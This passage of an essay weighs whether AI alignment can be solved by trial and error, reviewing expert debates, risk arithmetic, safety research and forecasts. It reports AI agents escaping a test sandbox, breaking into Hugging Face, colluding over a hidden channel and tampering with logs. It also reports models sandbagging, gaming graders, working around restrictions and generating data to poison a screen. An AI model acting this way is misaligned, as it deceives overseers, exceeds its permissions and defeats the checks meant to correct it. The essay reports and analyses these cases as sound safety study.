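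An essay replying to Hubinger, *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, has a longer full title, which adds that people would "likely" die anyway. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698, and Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769. Cugnot left out brakes, which no pump had needed, and is said to have driven the vehicle into a wall. In the essay's thought experiment, readers are building that vehicle in 1765, can study every earlier pump, and will die if they make a mistake.

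Someone who had thought about wagons as well as pumps could have foreseen Cugnot's mistake, because wagon drivers already had ways to slow a heavy load on a hill. That is mildly encouraging about foresight in general, though Cugnot spent four years on the vehicle and still missed the problem.

Several commenters objected to the essay. Some read Olah's scale as a measure of total effort, which would mean that people can by definition handle a steam-engine-sized problem, including any difficulty with the first try. Another pointed out that AI companies train many smaller systems before each large one, whereas Cugnot went from pumps to a vehicle in one step. The same commenter accepted that a new fault could appear at any step but saw no argument that one is likely to. This last objection seems right. The example shows that an easy problem can be deadly when nobody can test the last step, but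 the word "likely" in the essay's title needs a separate argument.

The essay also describes a disaster caused by competition rather than hidden faults, in which a company knows how to align a superintelligence but skips the work because a competitor is close behind. Trial and error doesn't help if developers have no time to apply what they have learned.

### What people can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the technique of training AI models on human ratings, answered Yudkowsky in 2022. He agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but denied that this stops them from learning through experiments and failures beforehand. Researchers can deliberately produce small versions of the failures they fear and see which remedies work, as engineers do with model aircraft in wind tunnels.

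Christiano also conceded to Yudkowsky that AI differs from most fields, where makers have to fix a product that doesn't work. An AI system can be useful and profitable even if its makers don't understand its goals, so nothing forces them to solve the control problem before they build the next one. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions but only somewhat harder scientifically.

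Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, disputes step 4 in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, where he puts the chance of doom at about 5%. He argues that existing alignment methods usually still work when researchers find a new way to make AI more capable. For example, they can train a network with an unusual design on human ratings much as they train an ordinary one. Some combinations need adjusting, which he considers an ordinary engineering challenge. He also expects AI to keep improving gradually, and faster in some areas than others, without a sudden jump to being better at everything.

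Pope thinks that AI systems mostly learn to do what their training rewards, and that developers can therefore prevent bad behavior by not rewarding it. He admits this is hard, partly because developers often don't know exactly what their reward systems favor. His argument is a good reason to expect that researchers will be able to apply today's methods to future systems, but it is less clear whether the methods will be reliable. For example, a person can rate any system's answers, even if the system has learned to get high ratings for bad work.

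Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who co-founded Mechanize, a company that builds environments for training AI agents, raise a different objection in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They argue that nobody can test Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. When AI models behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model trained to seem friendly would seem friendly whatever its real goals were. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning could be applied to a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

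They also reject the sharp division between before and after. They write that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off but can't take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, able to resist control in some situations and not in others, while people observe problems and fix them. They cite OpenAI's models, which they say became far easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and patched it.

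It is fair to object that nobody can test the theory when someone says extinction is nearly certain. But the objection applies equally to the prediction that today's methods will keep working on systems able to overpower people, which is also untested. S.K., who republished the essay with critical comments, points out that no current model could take over the world, so the fact that none has tried is weak evidence about what a stronger one would do. That is true, and it also illustrates Barnett and colleagues' complaint, because it means that good behavior today counts for very little. The patches to OpenAI's models are real evidence, though mainly about faults that users could see.

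### Gradual deployment

Barak offers the most detailed alternative to a single critical try in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* and the discussion below it. He expects companies to build a long series of models, each slightly more capable than the last and trusted with slightly more. In the Bob example, Bob would start as an intern, then manage a team, then serve as the real mayor of a town, and people would see how he behaved in each job. Researchers would have to get him from each job to the next, but never straight from a harmless test to ruling the country.

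Barak argues that this could end in an unexpected catastrophe only if every version of Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making ordinary mistakes at everything else, which he finds very unlikely. He thinks it more plausible that people would see many failures, explain them away and carry on. In his words, humanity would have "had many shots and missed them all."

One commenter in the same discussion replied that small steps don't remove the gap. At some point, failures change from ones that people can study to ones that kill them, and methods developed before that point still have to work after it. Another commenter answered that methods have to carry over across many changes that turn out not to matter, as when a machine built in America is used in Australia and usually works.

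A further comment in the thread defines two levels of ability. Above level X, AI systems could reliably hide bad intentions from every test, and at level Y, they could take over the world. If X comes before Y, researchers can catch and study deceptive systems only below X, but their methods have to work at Y. The deceptive systems they catch will be the clumsy ones, which may be poor guides to the rest. If Y comes before X, the first systems that try to take over will have predecessors that researchers have already caught in smaller deceptions. Barak's confidence amounts to a belief that systems will learn perfect concealment late, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to learn it before people can learn enough from catching them.

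The two sides agree more than they appear to. Barak accepts that AI could eventually be so embedded in the economy that humans could go extinct if every system turned malicious at once. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a lot from weak systems. Relying on trial and error means assuming that dangerous faults will appear first on a small scale, that people will notice them and fix the causes rather than the symptoms, and that the fixes will hold in the next model. Someone who thinks the first critical try will probably fail has to assume that at least one of these will go wrong badly enough that people can't recover.

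### How much learning helps

Even a modest risk of irreversible failure becomes large when it is repeated. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that companies build ten generations of AI capable enough to be dangerous, and that each has a 10% chance of an irreversible failure. The chance that all ten pass safely is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35%, so the chance of at least one irreversible failure is about 65%.

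If people learn enough from each generation to halve the risk of the next, the risks are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and the total falls to 19%. Learning removes most of the risk, but 10 of the remaining 19 percentage points come from the first generation, because no one has yet learned anything from a system of its kind.

| Chance of irreversible failure | Total over ten generations |
|---|---|
| 10% every time | 65% |
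| 10%, then halving each time | 19% |
| 1%, then halving each time | 2% |
| 0.1%, then doubling each time | 72% |

The third row represents Christiano's hope. If experiments on weaker systems make the first dangerous generation ten times safer, the total risk falls to about 2%, a bigger reduction than halving the risk afterward can achieve. The bottom row is closer to Yudkowsky's fear that systems will become dangerous faster than people learn to control them. In that case, the first five generations together carry only a 3% risk, so people would almost certainly see five successes in a row, but the tenth generation would then have a 51% chance of ending in disaster.

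These calculations assume that each generation's risk is independent. If one underlying fact decides every case, such as whether current methods carry over at all, ten generations at 10% could carry a total risk as low as 10%. Another limitation favors the pessimists, because nobody can learn from an irreversible failure, so whatever halves the risk in the second row has to come from milder failures and from experiments. It is therefore very important how well AI companies learn from mild failures, several of which happened in 2026.

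### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including a very capable unreleased one. It ran them as agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. It had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's technical report describes this as an unintended result of the models trying to solve the test.

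*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes what investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, found when they examined the agents' actions. Within four hours, agents had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Between July 7 and July 13, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately shared an unauthorized communication channel. According to METR's report, about 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seems to have been to find out how the test was scored. But one agent judged that another was acting maliciously and refused to take part, according to a reader who quotes the report in the discussion of the paper.

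OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. Its report says that agents began passing messages to each other in an unexpected way in May, and that in early July they caused an outage in the system they were using to do it. The break-in followed soon after. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses on its public products would have flagged the agents' activity as unsafe.

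LeCun calls such incidents "totally preventable." He says in an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents did exactly what their operators had asked, and he blames a "leaky and horribly designed" test environment. He is probably right that better security would have stopped them. His point that the agents did what they were asked is less reassuring, because the hospital's front-desk system did that too. If ordinary engineering could have prevented the break-in, the company's failure to use it is evidence that people may not make enough effort in time.

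### What the companies changed

OpenAI responded by tightening security around its research computers, doing more automated testing for weaknesses, expanding its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and changing how it trains models and handles incidents. Axios reported on August 18 that the company was pausing some of its training for two weeks.

A month later, a research model gained limited internet access anyway. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it says it now trains them with no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

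Anthropic reported similar problems on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes how Claude took unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal, but it suspended live internet access in all its internal tests. In July, according to Fortune, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in finding and reporting it "unacceptable."

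These events support Barak and Mechanize on an important point, because serious faults appeared while the models were still too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is also METR's main reason for rating the current risk as low. People noticed the faults and made real changes, but noticing took about two months at both companies, and OpenAI's first repairs did not prevent another escape in September. Two months is quick by the standards of airlines, but in that time the length of the tasks AI models can complete grows by almost half.

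Many of the changes also restrict what models can reach, without explaining why the models worked around the rules. Removing internet access from a test makes the test safer, but it doesn't make the model safer for a customer who needs it to use the internet, and researchers see less of how the model behaves there. OpenAI also changed its training, and later models will provide evidence of whether that worked. If the agents' main aim was to score well, Pope's advice not to reward bad behavior is sensible, but it depends on a scoring system that the agents can't fool.

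AI companies have also not matched aviation's system for investigating accidents. An international treaty, the Chicago Convention, requires governments to investigate serious airline accidents and publish their findings, although the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), found that governments had completed only 63% of accident reports from 2019 to 2023 as the treaty requires. After the Hugging Face incident, METR asked AI companies to log such events systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). One reader of METR's own investigation complained that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms for access, and wanted outside investigators to have the powers of the US agency that examines plane crashes. A flight recorder is also more trustworthy than a log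 that the AI system under investigation has tried to alter.

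## How far work on the control problem has got

The argument from ingenuity depends on people putting enough skilled effort into the control problem in time. One can test this assumption by looking at how well current methods work and how many people and how much money are devoted to them. In a newer version of the argument, the number of people matters less because AI systems would do most of the research.

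### What has gone better than expected

In the 2010s many researchers thought it would be hard even to get an AI system to understand what people value. The most impressive systems of the time learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, but playing Go could not teach it why a patient shouldn't have to wait in the cold. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Russell, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, were still debating in 2019 whether AI could ever grasp human values.

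Language models have largely settled that question. Developers first train them to predict large amounts of human writing, a stage called pretraining, and people often write about what they value. Any leading chatbot can now explain why registering hospital patients late would defeat the purpose of a waiting-time target. Most of the time, models also do what their users want. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (posting as evhub, 2025) called most current models "pretty well aligned." He wrote that the choice between what Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus model would want after ideal reflection and what a typical person would want would be close, and that he would probably pick Claude, but he was still very worried about later models.

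Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organizations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, quit his safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. He had once been much more pessimistic, writing in a Future of Life Institute profile for a research network, *Adrià Garriga Alonso*, that humanity would probably lose control of its future after a few generations of AI-designed AI if things stayed as they were. Even then, he assumed that a superhuman AI would understand human values and thought the unsolved problem was getting it to pursue them.

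So Garriga-Alonso cannot have changed his mind only because models understand people. His other reason, which Transformer quotes from his own writing, is that developers can fail at alignment many times and recover. He expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage, because each one needs a lot of capital, improves fairly slowly during training, and follows a very smooth trend. This is the same argument as Barak's case for gradual deployment, so any reasons to doubt Barak's also apply to Garriga-Alonso's.

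David Dalrymple is a program director at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research for the British government. In January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, after finding current models more aligned than he expected. The lower figure assumes no further progress on alignment. He also has hopes for scalable oversight, methods in which people use weaker AI models they trust to help supervise stronger ones. He made the new estimate six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

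Transformer points out that a 5% chance of extinction would still make AI perhaps the greatest danger people face. Russell thinks companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk people accept from nuclear reactors. Dividing a 5% risk by a million gives one chance in 20 million, which is closer to the odds engineers give for reactors.

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, has a more technical objection. He says researchers are still working "on easy mode," because models aren't really superhuman yet. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers relies on the raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Once a model writes plans that nobody can properly evaluate, the ratings reward whatever looks good. Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, agree that this is the important part of the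 problem. Nearly all of the optimists' evidence comes from models whose work people can still check.

### Why the present risk is low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August and covering its models as of mid-July, is one of the most detailed public arguments that existing models are safe enough. Anthropic argues that its models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that their known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also argues that its safeguards would probably prevent much of any remaining harm.

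Anthropic gives four reasons for the claim about unnoticed misalignment: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes that researchers designed to be adversarial, the way it trained the new models, and the results of its alignment tests. It says two of these make severe misalignment only "somewhat unlikely." Four modest reasons can together make a strong case if each would fail for a different cause. But a model that recognized tests and behaved well in them would undermine both the test results and much of the experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument and accepts that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

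Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version of this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of what the models could not yet do. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

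How far this good news supports the argument from ingenuity depends on why the risk is low. If it is low because researchers have learned to align models, it may stay low as models improve, but if the models are just not capable enough to do great harm, the risk will rise with every generation unless something else changes.

The earlier reviews followed a similar pattern. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models that summer "very low, but not fully negligible." METR's outside assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), agreed, partly because those models had limited capabilities. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted a different claim, that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development, but it did not accept Anthropic's argument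 for it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had no other evidence.

By August Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low." In November METR reviewed the research-and-development risk again, this time with extensive access to private data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Every assessment so far has been reassuring, though the margin of safety seems to be shrinking.

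The British government's AI Security Institute tests models before companies release them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026), it wrote that "alignment is not solved" and that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

### Models that work for the grade

A student who wants to learn and one who only wants a good grade often hand in the same homework. A teacher could tell them apart by announcing a silly grading rule and seeing who follows it.

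AI developers have a similar difficulty. Much of the training they give models is now reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and whatever scored well is strengthened. This could produce a model that does what its developers intend or one that does whatever it predicts the grader will reward. The two look identical as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

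Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did roughly what the teacher could do in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and company leaders preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The team taught the copies these beliefs through training because a capable model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may suspect a test. Each copy then got a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest about something.

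They ran this on two snapshots of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, taken early and late in a training run that included no safety training.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

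By the late stage, whether the model kept its word depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The same upward trend appeared in the average of fourteen coding tests about trivial preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, although it was stronger in some tests than in others. The researchers also compared an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI lets anyone download, with versions trained to cheat on tests. On average, the ordinary model shifted toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points and the cheating ones by 86.

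Customers never used these o3 snapshots, and safety training might have removed or reduced the habit. But Højmark and colleagues explain that it could be hard to remove because developers usually correct a fault by training on situations that expose it. A model that correctly guesses what the grader wants in those situations will score as well as an honest one, and it would also do well on alignment tests. They cite Anthropic's report of a Claude model that obtained the answers to a task without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks."

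This makes it harder than it sounds to follow Pope's advice that developers should prevent bad behavior by not rewarding it. It also weakens the optimists' best evidence, because a model that behaves well in front of its graders may have the right aims or may be good at working out what graders like.

Developers also screen training data for material that could teach a model to behave badly. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, looked for gaps in that defense at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to produce data that would pass a screen and still make a small research model misaligned, and let it practice against the screen. It succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favored the attacker, because a real one would rarely get so much practice, and the screen is one of several defenses. Although the study found a weakness,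 it is a good example of progress on the control problem. The researchers now want to use the same approach to find other weaknesses before anyone else does.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, thinks the whole field is at an early stage. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she writes that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on them. She wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of their raw evidence so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

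### People, money and promises

Stephen McAleese, who has tracked AI safety organizations, estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical work in the field in 2025, and another 500 on policy and other nontechnical work. The total was around 400 in 2022. OpenAI alone employs several thousand people. Researchers at Georgetown University found that papers on AI safety made up about 2% of AI papers published between 2017 and 2022.

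The difference in money is larger. By rough estimates, philanthropists gave a little over $100 million to AI safety research in 2024. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent around $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, mostly data centers. That ratio of about 4,000 to one exaggerates the imbalance, because it leaves out AI companies' own spending on safety, and because data centers serve customers as well as researchers. Still, premise 3 of the argument from ingenuity requires an effort comparable to the efforts that solved past problems. Fixing Y2K cost several hundred billion dollars, even though any competent programmer already knew how to do it.

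Money would not guarantee a solution, as the history of fusion power shows, but Greenblatt believes that effort makes a big difference. Transformer quotes him as writing that risk "is very elastic to how much people try." He has estimated that strong political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

OpenAI made the most famous commitment to the problem in July 2023, when it set up a "Superalignment" team under Leike, who then worked there, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years, and OpenAI promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had struggled to get computing power and that safety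 had "taken a backseat to shiny products." *Fortune* reported that the team never received the promised computing power. OpenAI has continued to do alignment research, including the work on reward-seeking with Apollo. The four years end in July 2027, and nobody claims to be close to the goal.

Competition is part of the reason such promises are hard to keep. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so it is a useful test of how much pressure a company can resist. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an exchange between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a critic, Nathan Calvin. Calvin pointed to deals for $500 billion of computing power and to a new version of the company's safety policy, which drops its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. He also quoted a comment from the company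 that "you can't do safety from second place."

Amodei answered that this has always been the company's strategy. He calls it a "race to the top," in which Anthropic shows that a leading company can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for the others. He listed things it had done to its own disadvantage, including delaying a model, supporting a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, and filtering out dangerous biology very strictly. He conceded some mistakes and defended the change of policy as necessary for flexibility.

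Amodei's examples are evidence that competition doesn't eliminate every safety measure. But the strategy works only while Anthropic stays near the front, so the company has a reason to move about as fast as its competitors even when its researchers would like more time. In September, a month before this exchange, Amodei had called for a slowdown in AI development, which suggests that he sees the difficulty too.

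Hurry may also explain some errors that could have been avoided without a scientific breakthrough. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several that the company disclosed in August. Anthropic had trained a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run, and had let unmonitored agents work with access to sensitive resources. It had also exposed the models' written reasoning to grading, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, so that overseers learn less from reading it.

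The incidents of 2026 have prompted more work on the control problem. OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to work on safety. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access its own employees have. METR is to publish the results of its assessments.

### AI as the researcher

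Several laboratories are working toward something like Good's docile machine, which would tell people how to control it. The Superalignment team planned to build an AI that could do research about as well as a human, run many copies of it, and have them work out how to align the next, more capable generation of AI. People would check the results and repeat the process.

The idea is attractive because, if AI systems do the research, the supply of ingenuity grows along with the danger, and it matters less that only about a thousand people work on the problem. It also adds to the argument from ingenuity, since earlier technical problems, such as buffer overflows, could not be used to help find their own solutions.

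Early attempts to use AI agents to investigate other models had modest results. In July 2025 Anthropic tested whether agents could discover a hidden aim that researchers had trained into a model. An agent working alone succeeded in 13% of its attempts. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised the figure to 42%.

In April 2026 the company asked Claude to research how a weak AI model can teach a stronger one. This problem stands in for the hardest part of alignment, since people will be the weak teachers when they train systems more capable than themselves. Each method was scored on how much of the gap it closed between what the weak teacher could do and what the strong model could do with ideal training. Human researchers closed 23% of the gap in a week, and nine copies of Claude, sharing their findings, closed 97% over another five days.

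The copies also cheated. In a math task, one found that the most common answer was usually right and had the strong model choose it, bypassing the teacher. When the researchers tried the best method on a full-sized Claude model with Anthropic's normal training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement.

A larger experiment followed in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults, including deception, privacy violations, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). Each automated researcher took one fault at a time. It searched the literature, proposed a training method and data for it, trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip, checked the scores on several safety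 benchmarks, and tried again. It also had to keep the model's general ability largely intact, because a model that refuses every request would be safe but not useful.

The best methods significantly reduced all ten faults. They still worked on a benchmark that the automated researchers had not trained against, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving Claude the human ideas as a starting point did not help.

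This comparison shows that a company can now use computing power to fix faults that somebody has already described and learned to measure. A few years ago people had to do all of this work by hand. Eight hours is a short time for research, though, so Claude isn't necessarily the better alignment scientist.

### Checking the work

Chen and colleagues chose those ten faults because public benchmarks for them already existed. Much of alignment research has no such benchmarks. No program can check the claim that a certain training method will keep a system honest once it is more capable than its makers, whereas a computer could check every line of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude helped to find. Anthropic's announcement of the August experiment, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), describes measuring success in alignment research as "enormously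 challenging," even though researchers can now measure many common failures.

When people have to judge an argument or an experiment for themselves, an automated researcher could unintentionally mislead them. Bowkis and others, cited by Chen and colleagues, argue that automated research is most dangerous where human judgment is flawed, because errors go unnoticed. The newest models may not yet be good enough at this sort of research to mislead anyone, since METR found no use for the tests that the models designed.

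A misaligned assistant would be worse than a fallible one. If it aimed for a high grade, as the late o3 snapshot did, it would produce research that convinced reviewers whether or not it was sound. If it had goals of its own, it could do slightly poor work on many safety tasks while doing its best elsewhere. Anthropic calls this diffuse sandbagging in its Risk Report and believes it would probably prevent any resulting catastrophe. The assistant could also recommend a training method that passes its goals on to its successor. People who can't tell whether their models are aligned most need help with alignment, but they are also the least able to trust that help.

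Optimists such as Leike reasonably reply that checking work is usually easier than inventing it. Solving a sudoku takes much longer than confirming the solution, and a patient reader can follow a proof they could never have found. Researchers can also ask several models to criticize the same piece of work, or insert deliberate mistakes to see whether the critics catch them. The assistant only has to be good enough to help align a slightly better one, so it needn't be superhuman and can stay at a level where people can still follow what it does. Greenblatt said that the basic methods of scalable oversight had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

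This works best against honest mistakes, since deliberate ones are harder to find. For years programmers competed in the Underhanded C Contest to write a short, readable program that looked innocent to an expert but secretly did something harmful. The winning entries are only a page or two long, and most readers miss the trick even after being told there is one.

Checking also has to be very accurate if good ideas are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an automated researcher proposes 1,000 methods and ten of them work. Reviewers accept nine of the ten, but they also accept 5% of the other 990, or about 50 bad methods, so only 15% of the work they accept is good. If they wrongly accept just 0.1%, about one bad method gets through and 90% of the accepted work is good. Running more copies of the researcher doesn't change this share, because it produces more good and bad methods in the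 same proportion. Only better checking raises it, and a model that can practice against the reviewers, as Claude did against the data screen, will make their error rate worse.

The proof checker Lean accepts almost no wrong proofs, which is much of the reason AI has been so useful in mathematics. Progress in making AI more capable is also fairly easy to measure, because developers can count how many more problems a new model solves. According to Calvin's list in Mowshowitz, Claude already leads 26% of AI development tasks. Automation could therefore speed up work on more capable systems sooner than it speeds up the part of alignment research that depends on human judgment, leaving people less time to finish that part.

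## What counts as strong AI, and how the definition moves the date

How long people have to solve the control problem depends on when strong AI arrives. Forecasts of that date differ by decades, partly because they cover different milestones. In October 2023, AI researchers gave even odds that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another random group of researchers in the same survey answered a question about every occupation instead of every task, and their even-odds date was 2116.

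Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, call the first target high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and the second full automation of labor (FAOL). For both, they told researchers to consider what machines could do, regardless of adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Yet the two forecast dates are 69 years apart, and the 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than 60 years.

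Grace and colleagues do not know why, but the order of the questions may have contributed. Before the FAOL question, respondents predicted when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a forecast review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, suggests that some respondents imagined people keeping a few jobs, such as the priesthood, or didn't think carefully.

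The survey also approached the question indirectly, by asking researchers how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they started working in it. If a researcher thought ten years had covered a third of the distance, the same pace would take twenty more years. The median projection was 19 years, close to the 24 years that researchers gave for HLMI and far from the 93 they gave for FAOL. That is some reason to think the HLMI date of 2047 was closer to what they believed than the FAOL date, although one area of AI may reach human level well before the rest.

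### Four targets and their dates

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, the public, and superforecasters (people with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's results from April and May 2026. LEAP's definition of AGI excludes physical work and sets a price limit.

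Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, uses a set of tests instead. A single system has to hold a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer exam questions in many subjects, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car.

| Target | What a system has to do | Who answered, and when | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
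| HLMI | "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers," unaided | 1,714 AI researchers, October 2023 | 2047 |
| FAOL | Do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, though a different machine may do each one | 774 AI researchers, October 2023 | 2116 |
| LEAP's AGI | Beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, and be on sale | AI experts, April–May 2026 | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
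| Metaculus's AGI | Pass the four tests of conversation, exams, programming and assembly | Metaculus forecasters, February 2026 | 2033 |

An easier target can bring the date forward to the end of this decade. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers to measure how well AI models did over 6,000 text-based work tasks. They calculate that, if recent trends continue, models will complete most such tasks at "minimally sufficient quality" 88–97% of the time by 2030. This forecast is compatible with LEAP's 2050, because a minimally sufficient contract is much worse than one written by a lawyer in the top 10%.

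The LEAP date also depends on a condition. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and 2050 is the median date if it does. Multiplying the two gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 with no condition attached, and the chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. (This is rough, because the medians of two separate answers don't combine exactly.)

Strictly speaking, the panelists were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Questions like this are easy to misread, because a panelist's prediction that 30% of colleagues will say yes can be mistaken for a 30% probability. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report because of an error involving this kind of question.

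### The same target with different forecasters

Definitions don't explain all the disagreement about dates, because a target that looks easier can have a later date. HLMI looks harder than LEAP's AGI in most respects. It includes surgery and house wiring, allows no exceptions, and requires machines to be cheaper than people, while LEAP lets a system fail at one task in ten and cost five times as much. LEAP is stricter in comparing the system with very good professionals and in requiring it to be on sale. On balance, LEAP's AGI should probably come first, but its median date is three years later than HLMI's, even though the LEAP experts answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress.

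The two groups probably just had different expectations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a third group, roughly junior AI professionals who worry about the technology. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

Forecasters have also disagreed about when Metaculus's definition will be met. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would be met by 2048. A year later Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters who had followed AI more closely, gave about a 28% chance by 2030. ChatGPT's release in between accounts for some of the difference, but 80,000 Hours also points out that people who choose to study AI tend to already think it is important. Readers therefore learn little from a date unless they know which definition it uses and who made the forecast.

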